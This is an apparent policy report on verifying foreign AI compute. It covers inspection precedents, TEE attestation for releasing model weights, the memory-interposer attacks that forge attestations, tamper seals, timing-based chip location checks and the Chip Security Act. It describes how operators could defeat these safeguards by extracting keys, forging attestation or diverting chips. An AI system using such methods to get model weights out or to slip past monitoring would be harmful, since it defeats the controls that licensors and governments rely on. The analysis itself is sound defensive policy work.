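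President Trump then delayed enforcing the law for a year while his administration arranged a sale. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the protection of Americans' data and the US recommendation system. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the 2024 law treats a company as controlled from a hostile country. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%. Oracle still stores the data and checks the software, much as in Project Texas, but it now owns part of the business it checks. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so the deal gave the UAE a stake while reducing China's influence.

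### US inspection of audit firms in China

Companies that sell shares in the United States must publish accounts checked by an outside auditor. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect these auditors, in any country. Its inspectors read an auditor's *work papers*, the file of evidence behind the audit opinion, and decide whether it was good enough.

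For years, China refused to let US inspectors from the PCAOB fully inspect audit firms based there. Chinese law requires companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country, and Chinese secrecy laws limit foreigners' access to audit work papers, as The Accountant explained. Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations* reports that the inspectors had never fully inspected a firm based in mainland China. The firms they couldn't inspect kept auditing companies that raised money from US investors. In the 13 months to September 2021, according to the PCAOB, 15 such firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audited 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion.

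Congress changed the consequences of refusal in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to ban trading in shares of companies that used those auditors if Chinese authorities denied complete access for three consecutive years. The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that China was denying access. Congress later cut the period to two years.

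In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on inspections, and PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost reported that the inspectors saw complete work papers, kept what they needed and questioned the auditors directly. According to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*, the PCAOB's chair said the access was possible only because of the leverage created by the law. The timing supports her, since China agreed within two years of the law after refusing for much longer.

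The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. In the PCAOB's reports, such deficiencies mean that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The sample was small, and the inspectors did not pick it at random. According to CFO Dive, the audits involved large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. The PCAOB's chair said the results were in line with first inspections in other countries, so we can learn little from them about Chinese state influence. Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, had also pointed out that the finding of complete access did not concern audit quality.

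Access seems to have lasted at least almost three years. The inspectors expected to cover firms with 99% of the relevant market by the end of 2023, and the PCAOB's *All International Updates* lists $7.9 million in fines on three China-based firms and four individuals that November. In July 2025 the PCAOB revoked a Hong Kong firm's registration, and the board's departing chair cited its "unique access" to Chinese auditors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Later evidence is weaker, because although the PCAOB sanctioned a US firm in December 2025 for failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China, it could have built that case from US records. The PCAOB noted in 2022 that if China obstructs inspections again, the board can immediately make a new finding and restart the clock.

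The Chinese government also had ways to limit what the inspectors would learn. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which would eventually end the inspectors' access to their audits. Since March 2023 Chinese companies have also needed official approval to give their auditors documents containing state secrets, so an inspector can read all of an auditor's work papers and still not learn about a contract that the auditor did not see.

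### Why the results differed

| | Huawei centre | Project Texas | Chinese audit firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of leverage | Sales to British phone companies | Access to US users | Access to US investors |
| Who chose what to inspect | GCHQ, phone companies and the centre | Oracle, under the draft | The PCAOB alone |
| Could outsiders rebuild the product? | Yes, for eight builds by 2020 | Oracle would have built the app | No, but they could review the evidence |
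| Cost of refusing access | At the government's discretion | At the government's discretion | Trading ban after a fixed period |

All three overseers could threaten something the company wanted. The audit inspectors' threat differed because it had a deadline and fell on companies that the Chinese government itself valued. BIS achieved something similar that year with its 60-day policy, after which China allowed end-use checks again. These are only two cases, but in both, China granted access soon after refusal began to carry a set penalty.

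A deadline depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. The president postponed TikTok's deadline for a year because he preferred a deal, even though the Supreme Court had upheld the law that set it. The Chinese government had reason to think that the US government would carry out the delistings, which many investors would have disliked but which would not have taken a popular app away from millions of Americans.

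Choosing the targets also mattered, but it was not enough. GCHQ largely controlled the programme in Banbury and its analysts found many problems, but they could give only limited assurance because they were trying to show that a complicated product contained no hidden danger. The PCAOB was checking whether an auditor had done enough work, which inspectors can usually judge from the auditor's papers. TikTok's overseers would have had the hardest job, because they would have faced a question much like GCHQ's about a larger product that changed faster.

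### Using these methods at a data centre

The licensor of a data centre could, without much change, copy the audit inspectors' deadline and their freedom to choose targets. For example, a chip exporter could make future shipments depend on complete access by a fixed date. But the host state could respond as Beijing did with PetroChina, and move its sensitive work to a site the licence doesn't cover.

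Reproducible builds would work for some of the software on AI servers, such as the programs that assign jobs to chips and record who submitted them. The licensor could compile these programs at home and publish the hashes of the approved versions. But operators update such software often. Huawei's eight matched builds also took several years of work, which suggests that suppliers have to design for repeatable builds from the start.

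Model weights need different treatment, because they come from a long, expensive training run that an inspector could rarely repeat exactly. A company that licensed its model to the operator could instead hash the operator's copy and compare the result with the hash of its own copy. This would show whether the operator had changed the model, but even a harmless adjustment would break the match.

The analysts in Banbury had an advantage that most licensors lack, because British phone companies owned the equipment and an engineer could take a binary from a working network and compare it with the centre's. In a data centre abroad, the operator could give the inspector a copy of the approved software while running something else, so a matching hash would be poor evidence of what the machines are running.

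Audit inspectors also arrive after the work is finished, but they can still read the work papers because US rules require auditors to keep them for seven years. At a data centre, the only comparable record is the operator's own logs.

A company that supplies a model to its own country's military could ask to station its engineers with the military permanently, as an equivalent of the centre in Banbury. But their security clearances would come from the government under scrutiny, rather than from the government that wanted the answers, as in Banbury. The government could then withdraw clearances from engineers who asked too many questions.

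## Hardware attestation when the operator holds the machine

An inspector who receives a copy of the approved software can't tell whether the machines in the hall are running it. *Attestation* addresses this by having each chip sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running, which a licensor on another continent can check in well under a second. A secret order to the operator's manager doesn't make the statement false, because the chip generates it. But the operator has physical access to the chip, and in 2025 researchers showed that someone who can open a server can forge these statements with equipment costing less than $1,000.

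### From the factory to the model weights

Suppose a US company licenses a model to an operator abroad. It sends the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on its own server in California. The operator can copy the encrypted file but can't use it without the key. The company wants to release the key only to machines that both run its approved program for serving the model and hide the weights from the operator's staff.

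Administrators can normally read anything on their own machines. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to prevent this. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the operator's software never receives. Intel's older SGX protects parts of a program. Nvidia extended the idea to AI chips with its H100 graphics processing unit (GPU). A protected GPU works only with a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary processor, and the two encrypt the data they exchange.

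Trust in the GPU begins at the factory, where Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each one and issues a certificate for it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens after that. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed parts of it from patents, talks and their own experiments. Intel and AMD also build a secret into each processor, from which the processor derives the key that signs its statements.

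When the machine starts, the hardware *measures* its software by computing hashes of the firmware, the security settings and the programs loaded into the virtual machine. These are the same kind of fingerprint that Huawei's inspectors compared.

The company's server in California then sends a *challenge*, a random number it has never used before. The processor puts this number and the measurements in a reply and signs the reply. Without the random number, the operator could record a good reply, change the software and send the old reply again. The reply also contains a public key that the virtual machine has just created, which the company will need to send its secret safely.

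A program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU in a similar way. According to Gu and colleagues, it collects five certificates that link the key behind the GPU's report to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate in case the operator has substituted another, and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then verifies the report's signature and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for approved firmware and drivers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs release the keys for their encrypted connection only after these checks succeed.

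If every check passes, the company's server encrypts the key to the model weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The operator's staff can intercept the message but can't read it. If a check fails or no reply arrives, the server sends nothing. An operator that withholds the attestation evidence doesn't get the model, and no official has to decide on a penalty. However, a machine that already has the weights in memory can keep using them, because the checks apply only to new requests for the key.

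### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a genuine key signed a statement about approved software. If the key has never left the chip, the licensor also knows that the chip is real and that the approved software started on it. But the licensor cannot distinguish such a reply from one forged with a stolen key.

The attestation reply doesn't identify the machine's owner or location. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft internet standard by three Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), acknowledges this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the crypto firm Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a suitable server can run it in a basement. The resulting attestation would look just like one from a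 Google data centre.

The reply also doesn't show who is using the model, because the serving program has the same hash for every customer. A TEE can even make this harder to find out, because it also hides a tenant's work from the operator, which could then truthfully tell a licensor that it doesn't know what its tenants are doing.

A matching hash is also only as informative as the licensor's knowledge of the software it identifies. The company in California can compile its own serving program, but it usually has to trust the cloud provider's firmware. Google doesn't publish its firmware's source code, according to the Ritual engineer, and Microsoft publishes its code but offers no way to show that the running version was built from it. The analysts in Banbury had the same problem with Huawei.

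Some components aren't measured. Large models run on several GPUs, and on Nvidia's B300 systems a program on the operator's side manages the links between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a tenant can't yet get attestation evidence about that program, its settings or the routes it has set up. The GPUs encrypt the traffic on those links, so a malicious program wouldn't necessarily expose the weights, but the licensor can't verify how the operator has connected the chips.

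Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. An operator with 5,000 servers could enrol 4,500, pass every attestation check on those, and use the other 500 for a security service that has its own model and doesn't need the licensor's key.

### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs in servers: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

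| Attack | Protection affected | Type of memory | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under $50 | Could read and alter SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key and forged attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations and passed Nvidia's check without protection |

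Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the Battering RAM device, and TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* reports its price. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both attacks worked on older Intel servers, so a licensor might have hoped to avoid them by requiring newer ones.

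In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates installed, and could then sign false statements for any software. They say their results affect nearly all the server TEEs on sale at the time. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, which may have led some licensors to think that only a well-funded laboratory could carry one out.

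The team also got past Nvidia's check without extracting a key from a GPU. With the forged Intel statements, the researchers could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while the check still passed. The GPU check relies on a trustworthy virtual machine, so it fails when an attacker can forge the processor's attestation.

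On AMD machines, the researchers extracted secret keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestations. That does little to protect a company that licenses model weights, because its decryption key has to enter the virtual machine. An operator able to read protected memory could pass a genuine attestation check and then take the key.

Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential, shares a secret seed only with machines that pass attestation. According to the Ritual engineer, the WireTap team also joined the blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and received the seed. Given a similar forgery, a company's key server would have released model weights, which the company couldn't have taken back.

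Both TEE.fail and Battering RAM appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, according to the references in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) that on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, software alone can extract the secret behind the attestation key and forge statements for any firmware version. A licensor can refuse to release weights to Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, but the physical attacks are harder to avoid because they affect most of the alternatives.

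### Why the makers' reply doesn't help here

Intel responded to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks by saying it had never claimed that its memory encryption would stop attackers with physical access, against whom the encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection". Intel didn't plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

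The makers can point to earlier technical papers with the same limits, but many buyers have understood the product differently. Gu and colleagues include a malicious cloud administrator with physical access to the machine and its memory among the threats that TEEs in processors address. Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access was exactly the threat these enclaves should guard against.

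The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary bank that rents from a large cloud company. The company has guards and biometric locks, and an attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live server and leave unnoticed. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that its purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze adds that a cloud company wouldn't steal from its customers because one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

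An operator under a state's security forces faces none of these obstacles, and its guards work for the attacker. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which is hard for an intruder to get but which an administrator already has. The attack takes only minutes, and the operator could take a server out of service for a week and report it as maintenance. At the $35,000 per chip assumed earlier for Megaspeed, an eight-chip server costs $280,000, so the attack equipment adds less than 0.4% to the price.

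It would also be easy to keep this secret, since one or two technicians could open a server and the state could threaten them with prison if they talked. The commercial motive Glaze describes would be weak too, since an operator that works for a security service may have no other customers to lose.

Attestation still protects against people who have no physical access to the machine. Neither a dishonest administrator working from home nor a hacker who breaks into the operator's network can read the weights. Attestation is therefore worth having for a licensor who mainly fears theft by criminals or a rogue employee, but it shouldn't be the main evidence that the weights are safe from a state that controls the building.

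### Stronger memory encryption

The processors in these experiments always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone who watches the memory can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Encryption that varied with every write would prevent this. *Integrity* checks would detect altered data, and *freshness* checks would detect old data that someone had put back.

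Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had these protections. Chip makers dropped them for servers because the protections slow the machine and are hard to apply to large amounts of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against Battering RAM. Integrity checks can help against Battering RAM because it interferes with memory, but they can't detect WireTap or TEE.fail, which only observe it. A licensor could require the mode but would still need another defence against an operator that only observes memory.

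Software updates can't change the way a processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic. Even if a processor with such a fix appeared next year, data centres would keep their present machines for some time, and a licensor would have to exclude all those machines to benefit from it.

Even with better encryption of the main memory, the H100's own memory would remain unencrypted. That memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, and Nvidia's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes inside. Gu and colleagues say Nvidia considers such an attack highly impractical. That is a fair assumption for a criminal with basic tools, but a state with a semiconductor laboratory might eventually manage it, and would need to succeed with only one chip to copy the weights.

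### Tamper-evident enclosures

An interposer has to go inside the server, so a seal on the case could provide the visible sign of tampering that Ansari's proposed standard requires. Some security devices go further, such as the hardware modules where banks keep cryptographic keys, which erase the keys when a sensor detects someone drilling or cutting into the case.

An AI server is much harder to seal than a bank's key module. It needs a large flow of air or liquid for cooling, and technicians regularly replace failed parts, including memory. If 2% of an operator's 5,000 servers needed opening each month, legitimate repairs would break 100 seals a month, and a dishonest operator would need to hide only one more among them.

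The licensor could avoid judging these explanations by treating every opened server the same way. Its key server would reject the machine until an inspector had examined and resealed it, even if the operator had only replaced a fan. This would be expensive, and the operator would probably demand spare machines or a resident inspector. The host state could still refuse the inspector a visa, but the number of usable servers would then fall month by month, which would give the state a reason to let the inspector in.

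A seal reveals tampering only if someone trustworthy inspects it. The host state could also copy the seals, or buy servers of the same model and practise until its technicians could open one without leaving a mark. The licensor can make this harder by using seals with random patterns and keeping photographs of them outside the host state. An electronic seal that erases a key when the machine is opened is more useful between visits, because the machine would then fail its next attestation without an inspection.

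Researchers are also trying to make chips whose keys don't survive probing. In one approach, the chip recreates its key from tiny physical differences in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing tends to destroy those differences. The Ritual engineer describes one such project as a four-year programme and thinks complete processors of this kind are years away.

### Revoking machines and tying them to a site

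Several recent proposals add a second signature to attestation, from an organisation that vouches for the machine's surroundings. *Mind the Gap*, for example, presents a protocol that combines the chip maker's evidence with the data-centre operator's. Intel's version, the *Platform Ownership Endorsement* in the draft standard by Bronk and colleagues, is a signed statement that a machine with a particular identity belongs to a named owner.

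Sakurai proposes a similar certificate that also works with processors from AMD and Arm. The organisation that manages the machines signs each processor's unique identity number and can revoke one machine without waiting for the maker. The extra check took only about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

These certificates help against an attacker who steals a key from a server in one place and impersonates a trusted data centre elsewhere. The stolen key remains tied to the identity of its original processor, which isn't on the trusted organisation's list. But the method assumes that the organisation on the certificate protects its machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to them. Anyone relying on a certificate that G42 signed for its own servers would still have to trust G42.

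Intel's draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, however, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) mentions an outside body that certifies a machine's location. A licensor's inspectors could record every processor's identity while they counted serial numbers, and the licensor could then sign the list. An operator couldn't add a machine that the inspectors hadn't seen. The draft's default lifetime of five years would be far too long, particularly as the draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. A licensor could make certificates expire after 90 days, so that an operator that refused visits would lose access to new keys within that time.

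A project called Proof of Cloud already sends people, on a small scale, to confirm that particular processors are in a particular provider's hands. The Ritual engineer thinks this is hard to scale because someone has to verify each processor, but it would add less work for a licensor who already plans to inspect the site.

A certificate identifies a processor but not its location. The operator could move the server the day after an inspection, and the licensor would need timed signals or another inspection to notice. The operator could also open the server on site and steal its key, which would then carry the right identity and pass every check on the list.

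Revocation works only after someone has discovered a problem. The licensor might notice if one processor requested keys for several sessions at once, which could mean that someone had copied its identity. But a careful security service would use the stolen key for only one machine at a time. If the service had already obtained the weights, revoking the machine would cut it off from future versions but not from the copy it had.

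The method is more promising where the operator's state doesn't control everyone with access to the racks. OpenAI and Oracle are to run the computers at Stargate UAE. If their own employees controlled entry to the racks and sealed each server, a certificate from Oracle would be meaningful evidence. Emirati officers could still force their way in, but they would have to do so in front of people whose employer had a reason to report it.

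### Whom the chip maker answers to

Attestation relies on the chip maker even if nobody ever touches the server. Sakurai writes that the maker knows the attestation key or the secret from which the processor derives it. If so, the maker could sign a false statement about a machine it has sold, without any further access to it. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all US companies, which raises the question of whether the US government could make them do this.

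The Ritual engineer describes a case in which US authorities secretly compel both a cloud operator and a chip maker, giving them the encrypted data and the means to defeat its protection. The engineer calls the chip maker's part speculative and suggests the authorities could use a national security letter. That seems unlikely, because those letters are used to get certain kinds of customer records, not signing keys. A court order is more plausible. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A judge in New York refused a similar request, and the courts never settled how far this power goes. Apple could also fight the order in public, which a company under a secret intelligence order might not be able to do.

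The risk of false attestation depends partly on whether the host state can coerce the chip's maker. If the operator is in China and the licensor is the US government, Beijing can't easily make Nvidia's headquarters sign a false statement, so the weak point is the server rather than the maker. The same is true in the UAE. China, by contrast, worries about the American maker. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any. If a Chinese operator used Huawei's AI chips instead, Beijing would have power over the maker, the operator and the building, and a foreign licensor should give the attestation very little weight.

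A US company that supplies a model to a US intelligence agency would be in a similar position. The agency holds the servers, and its government has authority over the chip maker. The agency would probably find it easier to open a server than to compel Nvidia or Intel, since lawyers and engineers at a large company might object to the order or disclose it. Either way, attestation gives the model company no protection that is clearly independent of the government it wants to check.

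European ministries that fear US surveillance face both problems when they rent from a US cloud company. Moving to a European operator would put the building under European law, but the attestation would still depend on a US chip maker. Arm, a British company, has designed an alternative called CCA, but no production hardware was available when Sakurai wanted to test it in 2026. Arm mostly sells designs to chip makers, so a ministry would also have to ask which company made the processor and whether that company or its government had access to the keys.

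## Measuring location and workload from outside

Attestation can identify a chip without showing whether it is in Malaysia or China. Timing the chip's reply to a signal can narrow down its location without a site visit, because no reply can travel faster than light. A licensor can also try to work out what a data centre is computing by measuring its electricity use or recording its network traffic. This is much harder, and most of the equipment needed does not yet exist.

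### How response time limits distance

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that an operator can fake them. Most proposals for locating a chip instead use a *landmark*, a server in a known place that the licensor trusts.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, as in attestation, and starts timing. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and converts the delay into a distance.

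Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 ms. The signal had to go out and come back, so half the time, 4 ms, is the most that a one-way trip could have taken:

maximum distance = ½ × 8 ms × 200 km per ms = 800 km.

Some links are faster than ordinary fibre. Microwave signals, for example, travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious licensor would set the limit at 1,200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so both limits exclude it. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms through fibre and at least 17 ms over any link.

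A circle with a radius of 800 km around Singapore contains all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. The licensor can narrow the area by using landmarks in several cities and drawing a circle around each, since the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign, so the chip seems further away than it is. If signing takes 5 ms, for example, the calculated limit on its distance grows by 500 km. The operator can add more delay but can't remove the time that light needs for the journey. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a short delay therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a long delay doesn't show that it is far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume the chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements can't rule that out, which would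 leave an honest operator no reason to slow its replies.

A licensor can get a tighter estimate of a chip's location by allowing for the usual detours on the internet, but an operator with a more direct connection can then make the chip seem closer than it is. If the licensor assumes that signals effectively cover only 100 km per millisecond, an operator in Shenzhen could rent a nearly straight private cable and reply in 26 ms, and the licensor would put the chip 1,300 km away, at half the true distance. O'Gara and colleagues list private lines and satellite links among the possible attacks. These don't work against a licensor that uses the speed of light in a vacuum, but that licensor has to accept larger circles of possible locations.

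Large circles of possible locations matter most near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there could rule out a location in China only if the reply took less than about 1 ms, including the time to sign it.

### The key, the landmark and chips that don't reply

The measurement shows where the signing key is, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. With a copied key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Researchers have extracted such keys from server processors, though the 2025 attacks did not extract one from an Nvidia GPU.

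The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies that a smuggler with a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument about commercial smuggling, because each chip has its own key and the work of extracting them adds up. It is weaker for a security service that has a laboratory and needs only a few servers.

The landmark must also be beyond the host state's control. If Chinese officers could alter a landmark's clock, they could make it record 26 ms as 8 ms. If they stole its credentials, they could set up a copy next to the diverted chips. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks, and mention one protocol that still works when a certain share are compromised. The licensor could also put a landmark in its embassy, which the host state's police may not lawfully enter. The host state would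 still run the telephone lines outside, but it could use them only to add delay.

A chip that is switched off can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method highly but note that it gives little information while chips are being shipped or stored. If smugglers rerouted a crate on its way to the data centre, the only sign would be a missing reading. The licensor therefore needs a list of chips that should have come online by a certain date and a rule for what happens if they don't.

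This would cause problems for security forces that obey the rules. Armies and intelligence services often run their computers on networks with no outside connection, where a chip is as unresponsive as a stolen one. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict as an open question. A licensor could allow some chips to stay offline and inspect them in person, but a state that wanted to hide something would ask for the same exemption.

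### How accurate the method has been

The method has worked in practice, at least with cooperative operators. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft. In that case, Alphabet owns the chips, designs them and does the checking.

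*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports location errors for GPUs rented from cloud companies. Its technique recognises each chip by its physical quirks rather than by a manufacturer's key. It could locate an Nvidia B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest honest landmark was further away. The paper presents the technique as a check on cooperative hosts.

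With errors of this size, response times can distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not one building from another. An operator could move a hundred servers from a licensed data centre to an army base 30 km away, and the response times measured from the landmarks would barely change. Response times therefore help against smuggling to another country but do little to stop a host state's own security forces from taking chips already in the country.

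Other remote checks might help to identify the building. A licensor can ask an employee to walk through the data centre with a camera under an auditor's direction, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate the video. They also propose *random return requests*, in which the licensor asks the operator to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. If 2% of an operator's chips had gone to China, 50 random requests would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, which the operator might not be able to retrieve in time. The check would be less useful if the chips had gone to an army base 30 km away, because a driver could fetch them the same afternoon.

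### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia presented a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but it did not say whether the tool would work against smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, under pressure over Megaspeed, Nvidia said AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool. Export officials will be able to audit the results, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers some of these companies, and that Nvidia will also check customers'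 sites after delivery.

CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on a report in The Register, explains how the tool works. The software collects readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with the GPU's factory certificate and sends them to a server run by Nvidia. Nvidia and US officials can then compare the result with the site named in the export licence.

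CafeF doesn't say who measures the network delay. If Nvidia's own servers send a challenge and time the reply, the operator can't make a chip seem closer than it is. If software on the operator's machine does the timing, an administrator might be able to give it false readings, which the chip would then sign. A licensor should ask which method Fleet Intelligence uses before relying on it.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Megaspeed alone is thought to have imported at least 136,000. The new requirement applies to companies that rent out computing power, so it would apparently not cover a defence ministry that bought its own servers. Nvidia sells the chips, issues the certificates and runs the server that checks them. None of this is under Chinese or Emirati control, which is an advantage, but a licensor would have better evidence if BIS ran some landmarks of its own.

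### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress want to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, among others, introduced a version in the House. The first text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

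Later versions of the bill are more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed companies to use audits or certificates instead of timed signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill.

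Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be regular site inspections, timed signals through a trusted landmark, or regular statements by a US company that it has kept secure control of the chips. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies, and may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Companies may also have to report chips that fail the check, including any that show signs of tampering.

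How useful the law is will depend on the mechanism chosen. At Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle are to run the computers, a statement from a US company could be good evidence. Elsewhere, the Secretary could accept a yearly audit that the operator knows about well in advance. The amendment also directs the department to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. A host state could therefore pass such a law and ask for a weaker check.

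The amendment doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so it would not help a company learn where a US agency is running its model there. It also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland quotes unnamed people as saying that by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill with minimal changes. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

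### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course comply, but never put it in writing. Infobae reports that Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia's decision in November to require its own tracking tool makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible for ordinary customers. Its announcement does not establish whether the tool would still work if a state tampered with the machines.

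Critics also say that foreign buyers will stop trusting US chips. Some compare the plan to the Clipper Chip, encryption hardware that the US government proposed in the 1990s, with a built-in way for the authorities to listen in. ITI, another industry group, objected in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* to a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods", which might make companies report what their customers' chips were doing.

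The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, replies that the text forbids the feared backdoors. Huizenga's amendment says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a *geofence* (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything that would seriously weaken the chip's security. But it also orders a study of methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, wording broad enough to leave ITI's concern unresolved.

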